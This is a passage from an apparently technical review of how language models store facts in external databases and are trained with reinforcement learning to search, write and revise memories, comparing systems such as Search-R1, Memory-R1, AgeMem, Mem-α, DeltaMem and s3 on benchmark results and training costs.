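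loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in the returned value and 1 for nearly everything else. The model gets no credit for predicting the returned value, so it has no reason to memorize it. It does get credit for writing the query and for the date in the sentence itself, which it can copy from the value that has just appeared.

To produce the annotated text, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mark up 1,000 documents and used a second model to remove the worst 10% of the lookups. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They then trained models of 124 to 382 million parameters on this text, and ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text without lookups.

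The table gives the results for the largest model. FactScore is the percentage of claims in a generated biography that are supported by a trusted source. In T-REx, the model completes short factual statements. The PopQA questions here concern people and things that few readers look up.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
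| Limited memory, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Limited memory, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model comes close to a model 18 times its size, and on rare subjects it does much better. It also scored almost the same as the ordinary model on five tests of general language understanding (37.8 against 37.7). However, random guessing scores 30.7 on those tests, so models this small have little of that ability to lose.

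Zhao and colleagues also compared their 355-million-parameter model with an off-the-shelf GPT-2 of the same size that received four Wikipedia passages with each question. Their model scored higher on FactScore (23.9 against 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 against 37.5), but much lower on T-REx (58.7 against 75.8), where many of the answers appear word for word in Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training data. Still, a model without this special training can get some of the benefit of the database.

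With the database switched off, all four models scored 8.5 to 13.5 points lower on T-REx than ordinary models of the same size. On FactScore, the two smaller models still scored slightly higher than their ordinary counterparts, but the two larger ones scored lower. This design therefore depends on the store being available. If a search fails, an ordinary model with a search tool can fall back on the facts in its weights, though they may be out of date. When a limited-memory model finds no match, the program inserts "unknown" and the model continues, but Zhao and colleagues did not train it to handle that case. They regard this dependence on the store as an advantage because a failed lookup leaves a visible trace, unlike a confident false memory.

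The separation between facts and weights isn't complete. With no database, the model still completes 38.5% of the statements correctly, so it has either kept some facts or can guess them from the wording. Zhao and colleagues say that some knowledge remains in the weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well database edits alone can change their model's knowledge. On TOFU, a benchmark that measures whether a model can forget certain invented authors without losing anything else, they deleted those authors' entries. A statistical test found no significant difference between the result and a model that had never learned about them. The deletion didn't reduce the model's other scores, whereas most methods that retrain the weights either failed to forget or damaged the model. On a test of edited facts that requires several lookups in a row, their model answered 69.6% correctly after a database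 edit, against 61.8% for the best competing method. That score is probably a best case, because the benchmark supplied a perfectly accurate database.

Training the 382-million-parameter model took 1.8 times as much GPU time as training the ordinary one, mainly because the lookups add tokens, and generating text took 2.2 times as long per token. Annotating the corpus took more computation than training the ordinary model. Annotation and training together took about 3.2 times as much, although the annotated text can be reused. The approach also builds its database from the training corpus, whereas *KARLA* addresses the more common case in which a user already has a knowledge base and wants a model to answer from it.

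### When facts are hard to separate from rules

The argument assumes that facts and skills are different, and that a developer can move the facts to a store and leave the skills in the weights. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that this distinction can be unclear. A mathematical theorem is a fact that someone can look up, but it also follows from axioms, and much of common sense is equally hard to classify. If many facts follow from a few rules, a model can store the rules and work out the rest, so counting facts one by one overstates the space they need.

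The counting argument can handle related facts, because it counts possible databases. Houliston and colleagues tested a case in which people with the same family name tended to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The stronger the link, the smaller the model that could memorize the facts. With a perfect link, the three shared attributes take about 17 bits per family, and each person adds only the 14 bits for a birth date. Basareh and colleagues found that models also exploited patterns, and so needed less capacity, for symmetric relations (if A is married to B, then B is married to A) and for facts that follow from two others. Weights are good at storing regularities, so the case for a store applies to the information that those regularities don't capture.

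A developer can find that remainder without a philosophical definition. Zhao and colleagues ranked facts by how much a lookup reduced the model's prediction error. Near the top was the name of a biomedical company, Veritas Medicine, that a little-known American politician had once run. At the bottom was the fact that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture, which the name gives away. They then moved different shares of the list into the database, hardest facts first. Moving none gave a FactScore of 10.1, moving half gave 26.1 and moving all gave 30.6. Half of the facts supplied more than three quarters of the gain, so drawing the line in slightly the wrong place makes little difference. Moving the easy facts too improved the score a little more and did not harm language understanding, at least at this scale.

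Deciding what form the facts should take is harder. Zhao and colleagues store triples of entity, relation and value, and say that it is unclear how to separate knowledge that doesn't fit this form. Feldman and colleagues let any short span of text count as a fact, and obtained about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, against 145 million for triples. Applying the method to general educational web pages gave them an index of about 2.2 billion entries. Their 360-million-parameter model predicted text better than an off-the-shelf model of the same size trained on 40 times more data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those are much larger models, so on questions of this kind a large store can make up for a very small set of weights.

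A model that looks facts up in a store also needs some knowledge to ask for them. When Zhao and colleagues examined 50 lookups by hand, 64% matched the right entry exactly. 10% failed because the database lacked the fact, and 18% failed because the sentence so far didn't give the model enough to form a good query. The rest were ambiguous or had several matches. A bigger database would fix the missing entries but not the poor queries.

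Most facts in a personal memory belong in a store even when the weights have room for them, because they change often and no rule predicts them. Examples are that a user avoids dairy or has a flight on Thursday. Some memory systems, such as the file-based one that records past feedback, also save lessons about how to do a task. These lessons are closer to rules, and neither set of experiments tested whether a model does better by reading them from a store or learning them in its weights.

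## How models are trained to search, write and revise a memory

Looking up a birth date in a database is easy to teach because there is one right query and a trainer can write it down. Searching ordinary documents is harder to teach because many queries could work and nobody has a list of the good ones. A personal memory is harder still, because the model has to write it before anyone knows what the questions will be. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for example calls by scoring their results. This works fairly directly for searching, but the link between a call and its result is much less direct for writing. Methods for training models to write memories differ mainly in how they deal with that.

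### The search loop

Search-R1, the system of Jin and colleagues, starts from a short prompt. It asks the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to put a query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two others. It gives no advice on when to search or how to word a query. The harness then runs a loop:

1. The model writes some reasoning followed by a query or an answer, and generation stops at the closing marker.
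2. If the model wrote a query, the harness sends it to the search engine and adds the three best passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the context.
3. If the model wrote neither, the harness adds the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
4. The loop repeats until the model answers or has taken four actions.

One of Jin and colleagues' test questions was about the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model that had the same kind of training but no search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The search-trained model looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears's name in the passage, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Although it already had the answer, it also searched for McComb, which Jin and colleagues describe as self-verification. The reward did not penalize extra searches.

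The only reward is the exact-match score of the final answer. Some training recipes add a small bonus for correct formatting, but Jin and colleagues left it out because their models already followed the format. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that also gives the model no example reasoning to imitate.

### From scores to weight updates

A single score doesn't show whether an attempt was good or the question was easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

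advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two attempts out of five are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one gets about −0.82. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +2.0 and the others get −0.5, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

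The optimizer then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the tokens the model wrote:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the attempt was wrong, lowering the token's probability stops helping at 0.08. This limit keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from changing the model too much. A small penalty also helps keep the model from drifting far from where it started.

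Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the same clipped objective but calculates the advantage differently. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. With the settings Jin and colleagues used, a token's advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 before the first search for Curious and 0.7 once the passage naming Britney Spears has arrived. If the final answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, the first query gets an advantage of 0.7 and the text after the passage gets 0.3. PPO can therefore give more credit to the step that helped most, while GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This only works if the critic predicts well, which takes some training.

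Neither method was clearly better. GRPO learned faster, but its reward sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO stayed stable. PPO produced the 7-billion-parameter model that scored 0.431, and GRPO reached only 0.350 from the same starting point. In the other three comparisons at 3 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO was ahead by about 0.01, which is too little to rank them. Larger groups of attempts didn't improve GRPO's final score. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, groups of five scored 0.350, groups of three scored 0.363, and single attempts, with nothing to compare them to, scored 0.410.

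Over 500 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's replies first became shorter as it dropped filler, then longer as it learned to search more often. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.479, compared with 0.357 after the same training without a search engine and 0.281 with a single automatic search.

Training with three passages per search gave the best score (0.431), compared with 0.375 for one passage and 0.400 for five. Jin and colleagues suspect that a single passage often misses the answer, and that five bring in enough irrelevant text to discourage the model from relying on search results. If they are right, the model learns how much to rely on a particular search engine as well as how to query it.

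### Why training skips the returned text

As in supervised fine-tuning, the optimizer should adjust only the probability of text the model wrote, not text the search engine returned. Otherwise a correct answer would teach the model to produce the Wikipedia passages it had just read, and a wrong answer would teach it to avoid them. Neither would teach it to search well. The passages also take up a lot of room, since the limit for returned text was 500 tokens, the same as for the model's own responses.

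The fix is loss masking, which limits the training objective to tokens the model wrote and excludes those from the search engine. The model still reads the retrieved passages and uses them to choose its next step. Removing the mask lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 0.431 to 0.343 and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.303 to 0.262. For the larger model, the drop was more than half of the gain over a single automatic search.

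### Learning from example transcripts

Supervised fine-tuning on finished transcripts teaches a model the call format, the choice of tool and the usual order of steps. It works quickly because every token carries information and the model doesn't have to find a correct answer by chance first. However, the training process doesn't distinguish useful searches from useless ones, so the model would also learn redundant lookups like the one for McComb.

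Good transcripts are expensive to collect, whereas large sets of questions with answers already exist. HotpotQA, which Jin and colleagues used, has about 90,000 training questions. But a trainer can't use ordinary gradient descent to work backwards from the answer to the query, because there is no way to compute how a slight change to the query would have changed the passages the search engine returned.

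Transcripts of good memory writing are even harder to produce. A long conversation can have hundreds of turns, and at each one someone would have to decide whether to save, revise or delete something without knowing what the user will ask later. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Memory-R1* that labeling every such decision is impractical. They used reinforcement learning instead, but also trained another model on transcripts from GPT-5, so the two methods can be compared.

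### A manager and an answerer

Yan and colleagues use two models, a manager and an answerer. After each turn of a conversation, a language model extracts the facts worth keeping, and the program finds related entries in the memory store. For each fact, the manager chooses to add, update or delete an entry, or to do nothing, as in the system of Chhikara and colleagues. When a question arrives, the program retrieves 60 entries, 30 for each speaker, and the answerer lists the relevant ones before it replies.

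In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained memory manager treated the second adoption as contradicting the first, so it deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager rewrote the Buddy entry to mention both dogs. A model relying on the untrained manager's memory could not tell how many dogs Andrew has.

The two models are trained one at a time, because if both changed at once it would be hard to tell which one was responsible for the reward. The manager is trained first, while the answerer stays frozen. Each training example contains one turn of a conversation, a memory that GPT-4o mini built from earlier turns, and a question linked to the current turn. The manager chooses an operation, the program applies it, and the answerer uses the updated memory to answer the question. The manager's reward is 1 if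 the answer matches the reference exactly. The answerer is then trained with the same kind of reward while the manager stays frozen.

The training set had only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, and the test set had 1,307. The table gives each method a judge score, which is the percentage of answers that a separate language model marked correct, and an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

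| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, judge | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted system of Chhikara and colleagues | 45.7 | 30.4 | 53.3 | 30.6 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 transcripts | 58.8 | 42.8 | 61.1 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 57.5 | 41.1 | 59.5 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 62.7 | 45.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 |

Training by imitation or reinforcement learning clearly beats the prompted system, but the evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation is weaker. GRPO beat imitation by 4 points on the judge score with Llama but by only 0.4 with Qwen, and PPO trailed imitation with both. The main advantage of reinforcement learning here is that it needed only questions and answers, not a stronger teacher.

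Some of the gain in F1 comes from learning to give shorter answers. Asked whether John and James studied together, a model trained on exact match answers "Yes", while one trained on the judge's verdict answers in a full sentence that includes its evidence. Both answers are correct, but the longer one shares a smaller fraction of its words with the reference. With PPO, using the judge's verdict as the reward instead of exact match raised the judge score from 57.5 to 63.6 and lowered F1 from 41.1 to 33.7. In a separate comparison of model sizes, training raised the F1 of Qwen2.5 7B from 29.4 to about 41, but its judge score fell slightly, from 58.4 to 58.1 with PPO and 57.5 with GRPO. For the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models, however, the judge score rose by 13 to 17 points.

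The trained pair also did better on LongMemEval, a different memory benchmark, without further training. With GRPO, Llama's judge score there rose from 44.2 to 55.4 and Qwen's from 53.2 to 57.8. With PPO, Qwen's fell to 47.4.

### Why a note is harder to reward than a search

The model benefits from a search almost immediately, because it uses the retrieved passage in its next step and receives a score after at most four actions. A note helps only if a later question needs it, and by then the model may have written dozens of others. Even a good note goes unrewarded if the search engine fails to find it or the answering model misreads it.

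Yan and colleagues avoid most of this delay by building training examples in which the question directly follows the turn it depends on, so one operation leads to one reward. In real use, a memory grows over many turns, and whether an entry was worth saving may depend on what the model does with it later.

*Agentic Memory* trains on the whole sequence. Its system, AgeMem, gives the model six tools. Three add, update or delete entries in the store. The others retrieve entries into the context, summarise earlier messages and filter out irrelevant ones. Each attempt has three stages. In the first, the model has a casual conversation containing useful facts, which it can save, though it hasn't seen the question yet. The harness then clears the context but keeps the store, so the model can use those facts later only if it saved them. In the second stage, the model receives related but misleading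 messages, which it can filter or summarise. In the third, it gets the question and has to answer.

GRPO scores the attempt at the end and copies the resulting advantage to every earlier step, so the final answer also trains the decisions made in the first stage. AgeMem's formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of attempts. With two correct answers out of five, this gives an advantage of about +1.10 for each correct answer and −0.73 for each incorrect one.

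An invented example shows what can go wrong. In the first stage, a user says that her sister is moving to Lisbon in May and that it has rained all week. The question in the third stage is which city the sister is moving to. The table shows five attempts and their rewards, which depend only on whether the answer is right.

| Attempt | Notes saved | Final answer | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
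| 1 | The move to Lisbon; the rain | Correct | +1.10 |
| 2 | The move to Lisbon | Correct | +1.10 |
| 3 | The rain | Wrong | −0.73 |
| 4 | None | Wrong | −0.73 |
| 5 | The move to Lisbon | Wrong, because a poor search missed the note | −0.73 |

Training on attempt 1 reinforces the unhelpful note about the rain exactly as much as the note about Lisbon. Over the whole group, the rain note's advantages add up to +0.37, so the model becomes slightly more likely to save remarks about the weather. Conversely, training on attempt 5 discourages a useful note because the model later searched badly.

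Errors like these partly cancel out over many questions. If a type of note has no connection with correct answers, training encourages it about as often as it discourages it, and the main drawback is that learning takes more attempts. The errors don't cancel if useless notes tend to accompany useful ones. A model that saves everything will also save whatever the question needs, so a reward based only on the answer encourages the model to save everything.

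*Agentic Memory* tries to correct this with extra rewards. One is the fraction of saved notes rated high quality by a language model that sees the question and its answer. In the example, attempt 1 would score 0.5 and attempt 2 would score 1. With the weights used in training, that lowers attempt 1's total reward by about 0.17, while the answer earns up to 1 point. This helps the model learn to prefer attempts like the second, but every step within attempt 1 still gets the same advantage. Another reward adds a third of a point for any update or deletion, whether or not the memory needed one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training raised updates from 0 to 0.13 per question and deletions from 0 to 0.08. These increases could reflect better upkeep or just the bonus.

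Training used only questions from HotpotQA. The tests added four other benchmarks covering household tasks, science experiments, symbolic planning and navigation on a grid. The average score of Qwen2.5 7B was 28.1 with no memory, 33.4 with the tools but no training, and 42.0 after training. The best of the other memory systems reached 37.1. For Qwen3 4B, the corresponding scores were 44.0, 45.6, 54.3 and 45.7. The smaller model improved by only 1 point on HotpotQA itself, against 9 to 15 points on three of the four benchmarks it had not trained on. This suggests that some of what it learned was a more general ability to work through long tasks. (A later section describes how the tools fared when others tested them in new environments.)

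The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.509 on HotpotQA when trained with the answer reward alone, and adding the extra rewards raised its score to 0.544. Most of the benefit therefore came from the answer reward, despite its faults.

### Scoring each step of the writing

*Mem-α*, the writing system of Wang and colleagues, keeps the shared score for the final answers and adds separate scores for each step. Its memory has three parts: a summary of up to 512 tokens that always stays in the context, a list of facts, and a list of events with dates. The writer, Qwen3-4B, reads a long text in chunks, usually about ten, and after each chunk it can insert, update or delete entries. When it has finished, a frozen model answers questions using entries that a standard keyword search retrieves. The reward for step t is

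rₜ = (share of questions answered correctly) + (share of valid calls at step t) + 0.05 × (compression) + 0.1 × (share of sound entries at step t)

Compression is 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the original text's length. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each entry is sound, for example whether it is in the right part of the memory.

The first and third terms have the same value for every step, so a useless note in a successful attempt still gets credit for the answers. The other two are specific to each step and quickly expose malformed or misplaced entries, but they can't show whether an entry will matter later, because that depends on questions the writer hasn't seen.

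The small weights have a large effect. Without the check on entries, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. Raising the weight on compression from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average to 0.525, and on one classification task the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176. The writer had learned to keep about 800 tokens of labelled examples instead of 6,500, which improved the compression score but left the answering model with too little information.

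The training set had 562 texts with questions, drawn from eight sources that included encyclopedia articles, conversations, classification examples and book chapters. The texts averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens. The trained system averaged 0.592 on MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark in which some texts exceed 400,000 tokens. Retrieving two chunks of the original text scored 0.502, and giving the answering model as much of the text as fit into 32,000 tokens scored 0.461. The learned note-writing therefore carried over to texts much longer than those used in training.

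The size of the memory helps to explain the improvement. The validation texts averaged about 10,800 tokens, of which the untrained writer kept 3,900 on average and the trained one kept 7,900, or nearly three quarters. Keeping that much makes sense when the task is to classify new examples by looking at labelled ones. It also fits the tendency of outcome rewards to encourage writers to keep too much, and it suggests that much of what this writer learned in training was to leave less out.

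### Scoring the memory itself

In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that the final answer is a poor signal for training a writer, because no set of questions covers everything a memory should contain and the answering model sometimes fails even when the memory contains the right entry. Instead, they compare the memory after each session with a target memory and reward the writer for making the right changes.

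Training a model to write and revise a memory requires conversations for which the right memory is known. Zhang and colleagues created them with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They started from 300 short descriptions of people and expanded each into a profile and 25 events. For each event, the model first listed what a memory should add or update, then wrote a conversation, with instructions to include those facts. This produced 7,500 conversations.

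The reward is based on entries that appear in only one of the two memories, the writer's or the target. A program pairs each of the writer's extra entries with the most similar target entry that the writer's memory lacks, ignoring pairs below a similarity threshold. Each pair scores the fraction of the target entry's keywords that appear in the writer's version. For example, suppose the target has four entries that the writer's memory lacks, and the writer's memory has five that the target lacks. If three pairs pass the threshold, two with all the keywords and one with half, the total is 2.5.

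- Precision is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which drops when the writer adds unneeded entries.
- Recall is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, which drops when it misses something.
- The two combine into an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 0.625 / (0.5 + 0.625), or about 0.56.

This score makes up 80% of the reward. The other 20% is for following the format and retrieving the existing entries that the writer needed to see. In the earlier example, the note about the rain would lower precision as soon as the session ended, without waiting for a question.

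The training improved Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The larger model's judge score on LoCoMo rose from 71.0 to 75.1, and its score on PersonaMem, which tests personalised replies, rose from 57.1 to 63.6. On HaluMem, which scores the stages of a memory system separately, its score for extracting facts rose from 68.0 to 80.7 and its score for updating them from 31.8 to 41.5, but the accuracy of its answers, which is what users would notice, rose only from 62.5 to 66.4.

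The design of the system mattered more than the training. In the same LoCoMo tests, with GPT-4o mini as the writer, the system of Chhikara and colleagues scored 57.9 and untrained DeltaMem scored 72.9. DeltaMem lets one model read the whole session and decide what to look up, instead of using separate steps to extract facts, search the store and update it. That change added 15 points, while training the 8-billion-parameter writer added about 4.

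The method is also biased toward the kinds of facts gpt-oss-120b selected for the target memory. The invented conversations state their facts clearly, so the writer never had to infer what someone meant from a passing remark or something left unsaid. The writer can only add and update entries, so training doesn't teach it to delete them.

Another approach still uses the answer as the training signal but credits each rewrite only for the improvement it makes. The next section covers this approach, along with training a separate model.

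### One set of weights or two

The most important design choice for modularity is whether the same weights decide on memory calls and write the answer. Jin and colleagues and *Agentic Memory* use the same weights for both. Yan and colleagues train two models, one for each job. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues train only the model that writes the memory and leave the answering model unchanged.

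If the same model both calls the memory tools and writes the answers, a developer who replaces it with a stronger answering model loses what the old model learned about calling those tools.

When the writer and the answering model have separate weights, the developer can replace the answering model, but the writer may have adapted to the one it trained with. Yan and colleagues rewarded their writer, called the manager, only when one frozen model found the answer in its notes. They then trained the answering model on that manager's notes, so it may also depend on the manager. There is some evidence that this dependence is weak. Training the answering model raised the judge score by 5.1 points with notes from a Llama manager and by 15.8 points with notes from GPT-4o mini, a stronger writer. Zhang and colleagues compute the reward without an answering model, so their writer has none to adapt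 to. GPT-4o mini answered the LoCoMo questions from that writer's notes without having had any role in the training.

Training the answering model can bring large gains. In the system of Yan and colleagues, the judge score with Llama was 47.8 without training the answering model and 62.7 with it. A developer who keeps that model frozen and trains only the memory calls gives up this improvement but can change the answering model later.

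## Training a separate model and leaving the answering model frozen

Developers can train a second, usually smaller model to search the memory store or write notes into it, and to pass text to a frozen model that answers. The frozen model can be a commercial one whose weights the developer can't access. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how much of the benefit of training remains when the answering model isn't updated, and on how well the memory model works with an answering model it never trained with.

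### A searcher that never answers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to find passages for another model. The process has four steps:

1. The program searches with the user's question as typed, and the searcher picks out the useful passages.
2. The searcher either declares the search complete or writes a new query.
3. The program returns eight passages, and the searcher marks up to three to keep.
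4. After at most three rounds, the program gives the kept passages and the question to the frozen model, which answers.

One test question asked for the year of a film about the inventor of a kind of solar house built from materials such as earth-packed tires. The first search identified the house as an Earthship and the inventor as Mike Reynolds, but none of the results mentioned a film. The searcher then searched for a film about the Earthship's inventor and found *Garbage Warrior*, from 2007. When the frozen model had only the results of one plain search, it replied that the passages did not give the year.

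The reward is the improvement over that plain search:

gain = (accuracy with the searcher's passages) − (accuracy with the passages from one plain search)

The same frozen model, Qwen2.5 14B, produces both answers during training. Jiang and colleagues computed the second term, the score with plain search, in advance and kept only the questions where it was 0. On those questions the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the comparison with plain search affects training only through the choice of questions.

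Accuracy here is generation accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference wording or if another language model judges that it does. To check this measure, three students marked 1,000 answers by hand. Of the answers they considered correct, 96.4% were also correct by generation accuracy and 15.8% by exact match. A frozen model has not learned to answer in the few words that exact match requires, so a searcher rewarded by exact match would often get no reward for finding the right passage. When Jiang and colleagues used exact match as the reward, average accuracy with Claude 3 Haiku answering was 50.5, compared with 58.9 with their own reward and 51.1 with one plain search.

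The table gives generation accuracy averaged over six question sets. The prompted searcher is an untrained Qwen2.5 7B that alternates between reasoning and searching. Search-R1 normally writes its own answers, but here it supplies only the passages it found.

| Source of the passages | Qwen2.5 7B answers | Qwen2.5 14B answers | Claude 3 Haiku answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain search | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
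| Prompted searcher | 51.6 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Search-R1, 7B | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

The s3 searcher trained only with the 14-billion-parameter answering model. Its gain over one plain search was 7.0 points with that model and 7.6 and 7.8 points with the two it had not trained with, so replacing the answering model did not reduce the gain in this test. The gain over the prompted searcher of the same size was smaller, at 4.5 to 4.9 points, and part of it may come from s3's different search loop. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, each answering model scored about 3 points higher with Search-R1's passages than with s3's.

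The searcher also worked on medical questions, although its training included none. Claude 3 Haiku averaged 76.6 when it answered from passages the searcher found in Wikipedia, medical abstracts and textbooks, compared with 74.6 using one plain search and 71.8 using Search-R1's passages.

### What the cost figures leave out

Jiang and colleagues report that s3 needed 2,400 training questions and 114 minutes on five A100 GPUs, compared with 170,000 questions and 3,780 minutes for Search-R1. s3 scored 56.1 with a frozen answering model, while Search-R1 scored 52.7 when a model of the same size did both the searching and the answering. Taken at face value, s3 got a better result in a thirty-third of the computing time.

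The 114 minutes are 20 training steps of 5.7 minutes each. A step takes about three times as long as one of Search-R1's because the frozen model has to answer every question and sometimes judge the answer too. The total doesn't include the time spent filtering the questions. Jiang and colleagues ran the frozen model on 169,615 questions and kept the 70,286 that one plain search didn't solve. The 2,400 questions come from that smaller set. Answering a question once takes much less compute than training on it, but a developer who starts with raw data has to do the filtering as well.

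Step 20 is also an early stopping point. When Jiang and colleagues continued one run to 300 steps, scores on most of the question sets kept improving. At 5.7 minutes a step, that run would take about 1,710 minutes, or 45% of Search-R1's time. They give no score for Search-R1 after a similarly short run, so the factor of 33 compares the time one system took to become good with the time the other took to finish training.

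Exact match reverses the ranking. By that measure Search-R1 scored 43.6 and s3 scored 17.7.

Even so, training only a searcher should require less training than teaching one model to both search and answer. An instruction-tuned model can already search fairly well when prompted, as the table shows, and the searcher doesn't have to learn what form an answer should take.

### Which part of the behavior improves

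*s3* (Jiang et al.) concludes that most of the gain from training comes from better searching, not from adapting the answers. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about models trained with the Search-R1 recipe.

They divided a search model's output into four roles: the reasoning, the decision whether to search again or answer, the query text, and the final answer. For each question, a program assigned each role to either the trained model or its untrained original and switched between the two during the attempt, with a live search engine returning passages. They ran all 16 possible assignments on 1,000 questions from each of two sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

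A role's credit is its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain. Imagine handing the roles to the trained model one at a time. The value of a role is the rise in the score when it changes hands, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the exact-match score when the trained model handles the roles in S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out role i. The weight w(S) is 1/4 when S contains none or all of the other three roles and 1/12 otherwise. The four values add up to the total gain.

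The averaging matters because the effect of one role can depend on the others. In Qwen2.5 3B, having the trained model do only the reasoning raised the score on Natural Questions by 18.8 points, close to reasoning's Shapley value of 20.6. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same change raised the score by 0.1 points, but reasoning's Shapley value was 10.3 because the trained model's reasoning helped only when that model also made the decisions.

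The table gives results on Natural Questions for six of the eight models. The last four columns are percentages of the gain.

| Model | Exact match before and after | Searches per question before and after | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 15.8 → 45.2 | 0.9 → 1.1 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 25.5 → 48.2 | 1.4 → 1.1 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
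| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 30.9 → 41.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 34 | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 2.1 → 17.2 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | 12.7 → 28.8 | 0.8 → 0.8 | −23 | 41 | 16 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 29.0 → 32.2 | 1.4 → 0.0 | – | – | – | – |

The last row has no shares because the gain was too small to divide. Chandradevan and colleagues state in their abstract that query writing never accounts for more than 15% of the gain, but their results contain three entries of 16%, two for Llama 3.2 1B instruct and one for a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained with PPO. The accurate figure is therefore "about 15% or less".

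The models also learned less about when to stop than one might expect. When Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the trained model's decisions with a fixed number of searches for every question, the best fixed number scored within a point of the trained model. For Qwen2.5 3B, that number was one search on Natural Questions and two on HotpotQA. The evidence is narrow because they tested only two Qwen models and picked the best number on the test questions themselves. One of the two models used nearly all of its four permitted searches on every question, so it had no stopping rule to compare with.

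Two of the four Llama models stopped searching altogether. Llama 3.2 1B base had rarely searched before training, and it still gained 15 points, largely because the share of its replies with a properly marked answer rose from 40% to 100%. A model trained on an outcome reward can earn it with any correct answer, including one reached without using the memory. A searcher like the one in *s3* can less easily avoid the memory, because it earns a reward only by providing helpful passages.

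### How much of the disagreement comes from the scoring

Both papers studied Search-R1 models, but Jiang and colleagues measured generation accuracy and Chandradevan and colleagues measured exact match. Jiang and colleagues also report exact match, so their results show how the choice of metric affects the scores. In every row below, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model writes the answer.

| Setup | Generation accuracy | Exact match |
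|---|---|---|
| One plain search, frozen model answers | 48.5 | 13.9 |
| Search-R1's passages, frozen model answers | 54.0 | 17.3 |
| Search-R1 searches and answers | 52.7 | 43.6 |

By exact match, Search-R1 scores 29.7 points higher than one plain search, and its better passages account for 3.4 of those points, or 11%. By generation accuracy, it scores 4.2 points higher, and its passages alone add 5.5 points, more than the whole gain. The model and the passages are the same under both metrics, so the share of the improvement that comes from search depends on how the metric treats a correct answer in a full sentence.

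The other paper's checks support this. When Chandradevan and colleagues gave the trained model's passages to the untrained one, exact match rose by at most 3 points, close to the 3.4 above. Under more lenient scoring, the share of the gain credited to the answer role in Qwen2.5 7B base fell from 38% to −5%. The metric therefore explains most of the dispute over search and answer writing, at least for Qwen models. Llama 3.2 1B instruct kept most of the answer role's gain under lenient scoring, so it had learned to give better answers as well as shorter ones.

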